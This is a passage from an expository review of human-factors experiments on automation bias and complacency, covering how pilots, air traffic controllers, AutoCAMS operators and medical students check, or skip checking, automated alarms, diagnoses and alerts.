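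One eye-tracking experiment found no effect of an aid's reliability on how much people looked at it. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They looked at all three about equally, and a display's reliability hardly affected how well they caught the automation's failures. People who watch three aids at once may not learn how reliable each one is. The students in Onnasch's experiment had only one alarm to learn about, and their estimates of its reliability rose from 67% in the lowest group to 87% in the highest.

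### False alarms and misses

An alarm can fail by staying silent when something is wrong (a miss) or by sounding when nothing is (a false alarm). Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, distinguishes two kinds of dependence on alarms. *Reliance* is trusting the alarm while it is silent, and so not looking at the raw data. *Compliance* is responding promptly when it sounds. Misses should weaken reliance, and false alarms should weaken compliance.

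Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this with 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. Each pilot had to fly to targets and report on them, search a camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watch gauges showing the health of the drone's systems. There were 10 system failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

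One group had no aid, and a second had an audible alert that was always right. The other two had alerts that the experimenters described as 60% reliable. One of these alerts produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced three misses and one false alarm. The pilots in these last two groups knew which kind of error their alert mostly made.

| | No aid | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
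|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time on gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Viewing time on camera image, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before first look at gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| System failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

(The delay runs from the alert, or from the failure itself in the group without an aid.)

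With the perfect alert, the pilots spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges and more time looking at the camera image. This was the experiment's clearest reduction in looking. The increase with the miss-prone alert is less certain, because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the published shares for the four display areas add up to between 104% and 111%.

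These results do not show that looking less causes errors. Pilots with the perfect alert looked least, but their alert never failed, so they had no chance to miss an unannounced failure. The reported viewing times cover only periods of low workload, when every group detected every failure. The errors occurred under high workload, while pilots were inspecting targets. Pilots with the miss-prone alert spent the most time looking at the gauges under low workload, but under high workload they detected far fewer failures than pilots without an alert.

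Pilots who had heard several false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, almost as long as pilots without an aid took to notice a failure on their own. They also spent longer on the gauges once they looked. Compared with pilots who had the perfect alert, they first looked 11.5 seconds later and responded about 18.5 seconds later on average. Wickens and colleagues attribute the additional 7 seconds or so to checking whether the alert was real. If a failure lasts 30 seconds, such a late cross-check can use up the time left to respond.

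Reliance and compliance were not fully separate. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect alert, even though their alert signaled nearly every failure. They seem to have distrusted it both when it sounded and when it was silent.

In the experiment with three displays, people overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. False alarms did more damage in the drone experiment, but there Wickens and colleagues counted the real system failures that pilots detected, not the automation errors they noticed. A false alarm is easier to notice than a miss because it sends the person to the display that contradicts it. Frequent false alarms also make people slow to respond to true alarms.

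### When the aid gives a diagnosis

A diagnosis could replace more of an operator's looking than an alarm does, because it includes what the operator would find, while an alarm is only a prompt to look. NASA compared the two kinds of support while designing displays for its Orion spacecraft. In *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft*, Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues (2009) had eight instrument-rated pilots deal with malfunctions during simulated launches, seven launches with each of two sets of displays.

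With the first set, called Elsie, the system sounded an alarm and listed fault messages. The pilot had to read these and the electrical system diagrams, work out which fault had caused the others, and find the right checklist in a menu. With the second set, called Besi, software diagnosed the fault, and the pilot could open the checklist by clicking on the diagnosis.

Pilots took an average of 43 seconds to make a diagnosis with Elsie and 24 with Besi. They spent a similar share of that time looking at the electrical diagrams (14.2% with Elsie and 13.2% with Besi), but the time itself fell by about half, from 6.1 seconds to 3.2. Time spent looking at the full log of fault messages fell much more, from 9.4 seconds to about one. The pilots' eyes also moved less often between the overview of faults and the messages below it with Besi, which suggests fewer cross-checks.

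Not all of this was due to the diagnosis. Besi's diagrams also showed readings as colored bars and hid inactive connections, which may have made them quicker to read. The shorter looks freed time for flying. In launches with a single malfunction, pilots looked at the main flight display 17.1 times a minute with Besi and 14.6 times with Elsie, and with Besi they missed fewer of the color changes they had to report there.

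People may use some of the attention that an aid frees to do other tasks better. Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, found a small benefit in 48 people who did four flight-like tasks at once. When automation reliably took over the tracking task, they responded correctly to an average of 5.22 signals on the gauges, compared with 4.77 when they did the tracking by hand. But in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students with reliable alarms spent more time looking at the tracking task and did not get better at it, perhaps because they were already doing as well as they could.

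The Orion experiment also tested what happens when a diagnosis is wrong. In two scenarios, a faulty sensor gave a false reading, and the experimenters had altered Besi's software to diagnose a fault that did not exist. The pilots failed in one of eight such launches with Besi and in four of eight with Elsie. If looking less led to more errors, they should have done worse with Besi.

A difference of that size in 16 launches could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the aid did harm. One reason may be that Besi's checklists often began by having the pilot confirm the diagnosis against a reading, so pilots could look less on their own initiative and still see the one reading that mattered. The detailed analysis of eye movements during diagnosis excluded these launches, so it cannot show whether the pilots who coped with a wrong diagnosis had looked longer at the diagrams.

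### The controllers who missed a conflict

These experiments all compare how much people looked at the raw data with how well they performed, averaged over groups or conditions. Such averages can match even if the people who looked less were not the ones who made the errors. The best evidence on individuals comes from air traffic control.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose more of their own routes. The controllers had to detect conflicts, or pairs of aircraft on course to come too close, with or without an automated aid. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second the aid failed on one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict better without it.

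Metzger and Parasuraman then found that the controllers who missed the conflict had fixated the radar less with the aid than without it, while those who caught it had not. This resembles the invented radar example, except that only some of the real controllers looked less.

The result is stronger because each group's looking was also measured without the aid. If the controllers who missed the conflict generally looked at radar less than their colleagues, they would have done so without the aid too. But the result depends on a single conflict, and a count of fixations on the whole radar does not show whether a controller looked at the two aircraft involved.

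Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, give less support to a simple link between a working aid and less looking at raw data. They studied mixed traffic in which controllers were not responsible for some aircraft, which maneuvered freely. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid. They did worse when the aid was imperfect, with a marginal trend toward worse results when it missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms. But the study found no differences in eye movements to the freely maneuvering aircraft. This is only weak evidence against an effect on looking, because controllers had less reason to watch aircraft that were not their responsibility.

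An early feasibility study, *Comparison of two point-of-gaze measurement systems on a dynamic ATC simulation*, came closer to testing why individual controllers err. It concluded that the controllers probably did not err simply because they failed to see the developing problem, and it identified at least three causes. The paper described these results as tentative and called for a repeat with more people.

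Recent research has moved toward detecting such failures as they happen. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) uses eye tracking to study how controllers in digital towers miss warnings. In a thesis on the same problem, Li criticizes the usual method of checking only whether controllers fixated on the warning, because they can look at it without noticing it. For the same reason, Metzger and Parasuraman's fixation counts may underestimate how many controllers had effectively stopped checking.

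Engineering students who had never used the simulation, student pilots and working controllers all looked less at raw data when an aid was working, so inexperience does not explain the reduction. The Orion pilots had between 230 and 21,000 hours of flight time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also found complacency in novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. None of these eye-tracking experiments compared experts with novices on the same task, so they don't show whether experts cut back less, or cut back on the readings that matter least.

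## How much cross-checking do people skip when each check takes an action?

A controller can look at the radar dozens of times but never at the two aircraft that are about to come too close. Click logs avoid this problem if researchers know beforehand which items a person has to open. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin met this condition with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system.

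### How AutoCAMS scores a check

In AutoCAMS, five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within target ranges. They run automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An aid named AFIRA then turns on a master alarm, displays a diagnosis and recommends what to do. In the original version, the operator acknowledges the alarm, controls the faulty subsystem by hand and sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

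The raw data are tank levels, gas flow rates and graphs of the last four minutes. Each is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and it disappears again after 10 seconds. Operators must also write down one reading every minute and click on a connection symbol that appears at unpredictable times. These side tasks create the multiple-task load under which Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency.

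The researchers score checking with a *normative sampling model*, which defines how much checking a task requires. For each diagnosis, they identify the readings a person would have to see to confirm it. The score is the share of those readings that the operator opens before sending the repair order. For example, confirming a leak might take four readings, because a blocked valve would cause some of the same symptoms. An operator who opens three of them would score 0.75, whether or not the diagnosis is right. Researchers can therefore measure checking while the aid is still correct, then test whether it predicts who will follow the aid when it is wrong.

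The score does not show what operators did with the readings. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey point out in *Misuse of automation* that similar faults differ in how the readings relate to each other, so an operator could open all of them and still fail to compare them. The score also counts every needed reading equally, even if the one an operator skipped would have been decisive.

### Training with an aid that fails

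Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested with 24 people whether experiencing an aid's failures makes people check more than a warning does. They told one group that the aid could fail, and gave the other group the same information plus some false diagnoses during training. The second group later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, according to a summary in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, and they had checked the earlier, correct diagnoses less than the others had.

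The experience had a narrow effect, because people who had seen false diagnoses did not look at more readings while the aid was silent, although it could also have missed a fault. Bahner and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in 2008 in which the aid missed faults instead. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. All of them first practiced finding faults by hand in a four-hour session and were later warned to cross-check the aid. In training, AFIRA then caught all ten faults for half of the students but missed two for the other half, who learned of the misses from the experimenter's feedback. The diagnoses it gave were correct for both groups.

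The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

Experiencing missed alarms in training did improve students' checking while the aid was silent. Students with this experience opened 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning. When AFIRA missed its first fault, 18% of the experienced group made an omission error, compared with 80% of the warned group. At the second missed fault the rates were 18% and 22%, so the warned group seems to have learned from a single failure during the session what the others had learned in training.

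None of this carried over to diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and 74% of the students (17 of 23) followed the wrong one, divided almost equally between the groups. Bahner and colleagues attribute this to the specificity of trust, meaning that operators judge each function of an aid separately. The students had seen the alarm fail but had never seen a wrong diagnosis, so they had no new reason to doubt the diagnoses. This resembles Meyer's distinction between reliance on a silent alarm and compliance with a sounding one. Learning about each function separately is sensible, since a bad alarm need not mean bad diagnoses, but it means that trainers have to demonstrate each kind of failure.

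The gap between 21% and 74% is hard to explain. Half of the people in the first experiment had seen false diagnoses in training, which presumably protected some of them. But even if every error came from the other half, that half's error rate would be only about 42%. Each figure depends on a single wrong diagnosis, and some wrong diagnoses may be easier to detect than others, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often people follow a wrong aid in general.

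### Did the students who checked less make the errors?

The students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the needed readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts this difference, but the comparison depends on six students who caught a single error. Those six may also have understood the system better, which could have led them both to check more and to recognize the mistake.

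The students' omission errors do not show the same pattern, since those who caught the first fault the aid missed had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than those who overlooked it. The experienced group opened more readings and overlooked fewer faults, but that comparison can't show that the extra clicks were the reason. Clicks per minute are a cruder measure than the verification score because they include readings unrelated to the coming fault. With so few students, a moderate relationship could also easily go undetected.

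The click rates also suggest that the physical effort of clicking did not keep people from checking diagnoses. Even the warned group opened a reading about every four seconds when nothing was wrong. At that rate, the students could have quickly opened the remaining readings after an alarm. They may have felt they had seen enough, or been in a hurry to deal with the fault.

About 20% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so after opening every reading they needed to reject it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute some errors of this kind to inattentive processing.

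### An aid that works for longer

Reichenbach and colleagues used a newer version of AutoCAMS to find out how people's checking changes as they accumulate good and bad experiences with an aid. The 88 engineering students had to pass a test in diagnosing faults by hand to take part. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the very start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

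These students checked much more than the earlier ones. In the two groups that had 20 correct diagnoses, those without an early failure opened 92.0% of the needed readings, and those with one opened 97.4%. One possible reason for the high level is that the test produced more competent operators. Another is that operators had less to do by hand, because the new aid also carried out the repair once they confirmed the diagnosis.

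Nine of the 44 students without an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one. Almost all of this difference arose in the groups with five correct diagnoses, where six students without an early failure made the error and none with one did. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were three and two out of 22. The figures for checking come only from these groups, so they don't show that the early failure prevented errors by making people check more.

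The experiment also gives little support to the idea that people check less each time an aid proves right. Trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks in the group without an early failure, but the share of readings opened did not fall significantly over the four blocks. Students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. Bahner and colleagues likewise found no decline in checking over their first nine faults. Two hours may be too short for the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model to appear; the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had used their GPS for years.

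### Looking up a drug before prescribing it

AutoCAMS operators always had the aid, so the experiments measure how far they fell short of a standard, not how much they would have looked at without it. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) included a condition without an aid. In that study, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for fictional patients on a simulated electronic system.

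Each scenario described a patient and listed three or eight medicines. One medicine was dangerous for that patient, and students were supposed to prescribe all the others. The system had a drug reference with a page on each medicine, and it logged which pages students opened and for how long. The experimenters told students that the alerts could be wrong and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

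Every student worked under three conditions: no alerts, correct alerts and incorrect alerts. A correct alert warned about the dangerous medicine. In the incorrect condition, the system failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned about a harmless one instead. A student could therefore make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine, and a commission error by withholding the harmless one. The table gives the results for the dangerous medicine, with short and long lists combined.

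| | No alerts | Correct alert | Incorrect alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page on the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |
| Error rate among those who opened the page | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Error rate among those who did not | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

The aid helped students a great deal when it was right, but when it was wrong, they did much worse than with no aid and opened the page with the correct information only a third as often.

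In this experiment, the aid redirected students' checking as well as reducing it. When the system wrongly warned about a harmless medicine, students opened the page on that medicine in 48.9% of cases, close to the 44.2% for a correct alert. They looked up a medicine far less often when the alert named a different one. Checking the named medicine could help them catch a false alert, but not a danger the system had missed.

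Students who opened the page on the harmless medicine also made fewer mistakes. Overall, students withheld the medicine in 64.8% of cases with a false alert. The rate was 45.9% among those who had opened the page and 82.8% among those who had not. These last two rates happen to match the omission rates in the last column of the table.

### How much did the missing look-ups matter?

Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. Omission errors rose from 47% without alerts to 77% with incorrect ones, and a rough estimate from their figures is that missed look-ups account for 7 to 12 of those 30 percentage points. With incorrect alerts, the error rate was 45.9% when students opened the right page and 82.8% when they didn't. If those rates had held but students had opened the page as often as they did without alerts, the overall error rate would have been about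 65%, or 12 points lower. Using the error rates from the condition without alerts gives the estimate of 7 points.

Most of the increase therefore has another cause. Without alerts, 42.5% of the students who skipped the page avoided the dangerous medicine, presumably because they already knew about the danger or noticed it in the patient's history. With an incorrect alert, only 17.2% of those who skipped the page avoided the medicine. The aid seems to have reduced students' own search for problems as well as their use of the reference, but a log of opened pages cannot record that search. The estimate is only a guide because students chose when to look something up, and those who opened a page may have been more careful in general or already suspected a problem.

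Students also spent less of their time reading the reference when they had alerts. In scenarios where they opened at least one page, they spent 34% of their time reading without alerts, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who made errors with incorrect alerts spent a slightly smaller share of their time reading than those who did not: 24.7% against 28.4% for omission errors across all conditions, and 23.6% against 29.7% for commission errors.

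### What a check costs in each setting

Checking a reading in AutoCAMS takes a click and a glance at a number or a graph. Checking a page in the drug reference also takes a click, but the student then has to read about the medicine and compare it with the patient's conditions, allergies and test results. More effort per check should mean fewer checks. The results from the two settings are consistent with that, but 60% of the needed readings and 15% of the needed pages are not comparable figures. The 60% is an average share of several items, while the 15% is the proportion of scenarios in which students opened one particular item.

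The number of checks needed also differs. In AutoCAMS, a trained operator can tell from the diagnosis which few readings to open. A student looking for a danger that the alerts missed doesn't know which medicine it concerns, and may have to read all three pages in a short list or all eight in a long one. To check an alert about a named medicine, the student needs to read only one page. This might explain, without attentional capture, why students checked alerts more than they checked for missed dangers. But if the number of pages were the main reason, students should have opened the dangerous medicine's page much less often in the long lists. With incorrect alerts, they opened it in 17.5% of the short lists and 13.3% of the long ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

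Longer lists had a clearer effect on reading. The share of time that students spent on the reference fell from 33.6% with three medicines to 19.5% with eight. The median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds with a short list and 5 minutes 25 seconds with a long one, so students read the reference for very roughly a minute in both cases. They appear to have spread a similar amount of reading over more medicines by choice, since they had no time limit.

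AutoCAMS operators had spent hours in training diagnosing faults by hand, so they could do the aid's job, but they couldn't know a tank's level without opening the readings. The medical students' only training on the prescribing system was an instructional video, which showed a correct alert and how to use the reference. But they had years of study, so skipping the reference page for a medicine they knew well could be reasonable. Experienced doctors would know more and might open even fewer pages without making more errors.

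## Why do people follow wrong advice after inspecting the evidence against it?

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students who received a wrong alert and opened the page on the dangerous medicine still prescribed it nearly half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the page. The readings in AutoCAMS are simpler, with a few numbers and graphs that either fit the diagnosis or contradict it. Yet some people who opened every reading they needed to reject a wrong diagnosis still followed it.

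Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) named two causes of commission errors. People either don't look at the evidence against the advice, or they look at it and discount it. Manzey and colleagues added a third cause, looking without seeing, in which a person opens or looks at an item but doesn't take in what it shows.

### A wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent four and a half hours learning to diagnose AutoCAMS faults by hand, and all passed a written test. On another day they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Nobody had an aid in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, 14 students continued by hand and 42 had one of three aids. The simplest aid gave only a diagnosis. Another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried them out once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters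 told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

The aid correctly diagnosed the 18 faults in these three blocks. On average, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses, and this share did not fall over time. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues see this as learning to check efficiently, because a student can skip those readings and still catch any error.

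At the end of the fourth block, another fault occurred and the aid misdiagnosed it. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every needed reading, and only seven had skipped any. The share of needed readings opened did not differ significantly between students who followed the diagnosis and those who rejected it.

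This seems to contradict the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which students who followed a wrong diagnosis had earlier opened far fewer of the needed readings than those who rejected it. But the students there skipped many more readings overall, which could account for many of their errors. When nearly everyone opens nearly every reading, most of the remaining errors must have another explanation.

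The comparison of the three aids gives no sign that lighter checking led to more errors. Students with the most automated aid spent less time checking than those with the simplest one. For some faults, they also needed to run a test, such as operating a control and watching the effect, to decide between two possible diagnoses, and they often skipped it. Yet only five of these 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other two groups. Differences this small may be due to chance.

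### Slowing down at a contradiction

The click log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, students who later followed its wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as those who later rejected it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, and the others continued at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the students who slowed down had noticed the conflict between the readings and the diagnosis and worked on it, and that the others had not noticed it.

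The students who caught the error probably slowed down because they had noticed something wrong, so the result does not show that the others would have caught it if told to look longer. The result is also an average over all the readings a student opened, so it does not show which reading made them stop.

Beforehand, the students who went on to make the error spent as long on each reading as the others did. If they had gradually been paying less attention while the others stayed alert, one might expect them to have gone faster. Perhaps everyone was skimming by then, and the contradiction stood out to only some students. Or time per reading may be too crude a measure to show whether students were taking in what they looked at.

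Students might have kept to their usual pace because they didn't take in the value, misread it, or took it in and immediately discounted it. Manzey and colleagues thought these times made discounting unlikely, but they also called the data inconclusive and ran another experiment to find out what students had seen.

### Asking students what they had seen

Reichenbach and colleagues first reported this experiment with 88 students. The program stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The experimenters compared the answers with the click log.

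Each error fell into one of three categories. In an incomplete check, the student had not opened every needed reading. In looking without seeing, the student had opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed. In discounting the evidence, the student had opened them all and reported them correctly but still followed the aid.

| | First experiment | Experiment with recall questions |
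|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Incomplete check | 7 | 6 |
| Complete check | 11 | 5 |
| Complete check, incorrect recall | not asked | 4 |
| Complete check, correct recall | not asked | 1 |

Three of the four students with incorrect recall said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. It had been much lower, but the fault named by the aid would have produced a standard flow. The fourth student could not report how two readings were related, despite having opened both, according to the log. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the needed readings they had checked.

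The difference between four out of five and four out of 77 is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the smaller group has only five students. Its meaning is less clear, because several different failures can lead to a wrong answer to a recall question.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues compare their finding to *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. People are usually more likely to miss an object when they are busy with another task and when they don't expect the object. Both conditions were present in the gorilla experiment by Simons and Chabris.

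The comparison is imperfect because the gorilla had nothing to do with the viewers' task, whereas the AutoCAMS students opened the nitrogen reading to check it. Mumaw and Billman give a closer example, in which a pilot can look at the flaps to confirm that they are extended for takeoff and fail to see that the setting is wrong. They say this happened in the Spanair flight 5022 accident. The pilot is looking for the information that matters but expects it to be the same as always.

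Repeated checking of a reliable aid could create the same expectation. The aid in the first AutoCAMS experiment was right 18 times before it failed, so each earlier check had confirmed its advice. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students still followed the checking routine they had learned in training but no longer gave it their attention. Duley and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for why people missed malfunctions on gauges directly in front of them.

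If this is right, errors should be more common after a longer run of correct diagnoses, because people have more time to slip into a routine. In the experiment with recall questions, errors were no more common after the longer run. The expectation that the aid will be right may form within the first few uses, or students may bring it from practice, when the aid was also always right.

### Forgotten or misread?

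It seems unlikely that the students read the nitrogen flow correctly and then forgot it. The questions came immediately after the decision, and almost all the students who caught the error remembered what they had checked.

But the students who rejected the diagnosis had more reason to remember the low flow, because it was their ground for rejecting it. If they behaved like the students in the first experiment, they had also spent longer on the readings. A student who saw a low value and saw no significance in it could easily forget it within seconds. Students who had just accepted a correct diagnosis would make a fairer comparison, since they too had no conflict to remember. However, their answers would be hard to interpret, because they could work out the right values from the diagnosis without remembering them.

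The same problem affects the three students who reported a standard flow. They may have misread the display as showing the value they expected. They may not have taken in the value at all, and worked out an answer from the diagnosis when the experimenters asked. Or they may have read the low value correctly, forgotten it and reconstructed an answer. They had also just accepted the diagnosis, which may have inclined them to report evidence that justified their decision.

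People can remember evidence that never existed. In the simulator study that defined automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. The pilots could not have misread or forgotten cues that were never there, so the memories must have come from what they expected. The three AutoCAMS students could also have arrived at a standard nitrogen flow from expectation, regardless of what they had seen.

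Manzey and colleagues think it unlikely that students misread the values to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. A clear contradiction does make misreading less likely, but it also makes an attentive person less likely to miss the conflict, so it does not much favor either explanation. Time per reading does not distinguish the two explanations either, because a student who misread the flow as normal would have had no reason to slow down.

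Researchers could separate the explanations by asking students about details that the diagnosis does not predict, such as the exact level of a tank or the shape of a graph. A student who could report these but gave the wrong nitrogen flow must have paid attention to the display and probably misread or forgot that value. A student who knew none of them more likely took in very little. Asking before the student decides would remove the temptation to justify a decision, but it might prompt the student to look again.

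Whether a student misread the flow or never took it in makes little difference to the question of whether people err because they look less. In both cases, the student opened the reading that contradicted the aid but did not learn what it showed. A student who read it correctly and then forgot it had the information for at least a moment, but failed to compare it with the diagnosis.

### Did they understand what they saw?

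A person can also read a value correctly without realizing that it contradicts the aid, though there is good evidence that this was not the problem for the AutoCAMS students. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid worked out the same fault from the same readings. They had more practice, since they had diagnosed 24 faults by hand in the preceding blocks and the students with an aid had diagnosed six. But the four groups diagnosed between 81% and 87% of the faults correctly in the first block, before anyone had an aid, and the students who then used an aid were about as accurate by hand in the last block as in the first.

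Lack of knowledge can therefore explain some of the 18 errors, but probably not most of them. However, the two groups had slightly different tasks. Students without an aid had to build a diagnosis from the readings, which forced them to think about what the readings meant, while students with an aid only had to decide whether the readings fit a diagnosis already on the screen. A student who can make a diagnosis unaided may still be careless when checking a suggested one.

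Understanding is a much more serious problem in the experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), where nine pilots fixated an altitude mode that would keep their Boeing 747 from descending and did nothing about it. The experiment was a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with several events designed to test monitoring. The 20 pilots who took part were experienced. They flew for two US airlines, half of them as captains, and the 747-400 was the only plane they flew, according to *What's it doing now?*, a talk Mumaw gave in 2000 when the data had just been collected.

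In three of these events, the experimenters changed a label on the automation mode display to see whether the pilots would notice. Mumaw and Billman report that, across manipulations of this kind, very few of the pilots who fixated the wrong information corrected it. These pilots failed to notice a problem that nothing had alerted them to, so their errors were omission errors, not cases of following bad advice.

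Mumaw said the study was meant to determine whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan poorly or because they do not know how the system behaves. There was already reason to suspect the second. In the talk, Mumaw listed known gaps in pilots' understanding of their automation, including how it controls the vertical path, which is the part that failed in the descent event. He attributed such gaps partly to training that covered only the basics and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, with little feedback about what the system was doing.

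The pilots were surprised when the plane stayed level, but they would have been surprised whether they had overlooked the label or misunderstood it. To find out which had happened, the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes after the flight.

### Did they discount it?

Only one of the 11 students in the recall experiment knew what the readings showed and followed the aid anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason. In the three scenario studies, Skitka had also found little sign that students discounted the gauges. Students who read about a computer that disagreed with the gauges showed no overall preference for the computer.

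The students in AutoCAMS had to find and interpret the evidence themselves, unlike those in the scenarios, but their classification depended on their memory. A student who saw the low flow, decided that the aid must be right and then reported a standard flow would be classified as looking without seeing. The true number of discounters could therefore be higher than one, but it cannot exceed five among those who checked completely.

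The number may also be low because AutoCAMS gives clear readings, the students had passed a test in interpreting them, and the experimenters had warned that the aid could be wrong. Evidence outside the laboratory is often ambiguous, and then it can be reasonable to give a usually reliable aid more weight than one's own reading. For example, the missing buoy that the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* explained away was ambiguous evidence.

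An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe, comes closer to this. Pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail, with or without an aid. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid when it was right, but worse than without an aid when it was wrong, especially if it recommended actions. They followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the plane's motion that something else was happening.

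Skipped checks do not explain these errors well, because pilots can choose not to open a reading but cannot avoid feeling the plane move. They may not have paid attention to the sensation, may have been unsure what it meant, or may have noticed it and trusted the aid more. We cannot tell which happened without a record of what each pilot took in. The result suggests that experiments with AutoCAMS may underestimate how much people discount contrary evidence in settings where it has to be interpreted.

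### Habits of relying on the aid

The AutoCAMS experiments recorded only one critical error per student, at the end of the session, so they do not show whether the same people would make it again. Skitka's flying task offers some evidence because it included six wrong recommendations. If every student had followed each one with the average probability of 65%, about three of the 39 in the analysis would have followed all six, but nine did. Some students therefore seem to have relied on the aid out of habit, while others judged it case by case.

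Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, or who believed that following it would make them more accurate, made more errors of both commission and omission. Either belief could lead a person to skip the gauges, look at them without much attention or dismiss what they showed, and the data can't be used to tell which happened. The students gave their views after the task, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than what led them to do it.

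Mosier and colleagues found a similar link between responsibility and performance in airline pilots. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who reported their own sense of accountability were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. The extra checks may have prevented the errors, but these pilots may also have taken in more of what they looked at. Counts of double-checks cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers found the pattern only in an analysis after the fact.

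### How often does a complete check fail?

In the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Checking could still make a difference. Most students in these experiments opened most of the readings, so many of the errors could have followed complete checks even if such checks seldom failed.

Suppose that 70 of the 88 students in the recall experiment checked the last diagnosis completely. This number is invented because the published results do not give the real one. Five errors among those 70 students would be 7%, and six among the other 18 would be 33%. A complete check would then be far safer than an incomplete one, even though almost half of the errors came after complete checks.

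The division into complete and incomplete checks is also imprecise. A student who opened three of four needed readings counts as having checked incompletely, even if one of those three already contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues mention that students who missed the wrong diagnosis had opened "some or all of the contradictory system parameters". Some of the 13 errors after incomplete checks may therefore also have occurred because students opened a contradictory reading without registering it, and opening the last reading might not have prevented those errors.

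A student may have skipped the last reading because the first ones seemed normal. Inattentive reading can lead to an incomplete check, because someone who takes in little from each reading has no reason to keep looking. The click log would show only the missing reading, so a researcher might conclude that the student erred by looking too little.

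## Do overlays and highlights make people miss what is not marked?

Students in AutoCAMS had to open each reading, so every check meant deliberately turning away from the diagnosis. Some aids remove that step by putting their output over the raw data. A *head-up display* shows flight information on a transparent panel in front of the windshield, and a helmet-mounted display can show an arrow toward a target or a frame around it. The pilot can read the symbols and watch the scene behind them with hardly any eye movement. Researchers can therefore use overlays to test whether people miss things only because they are looking elsewhere.

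### Capture and tunneling

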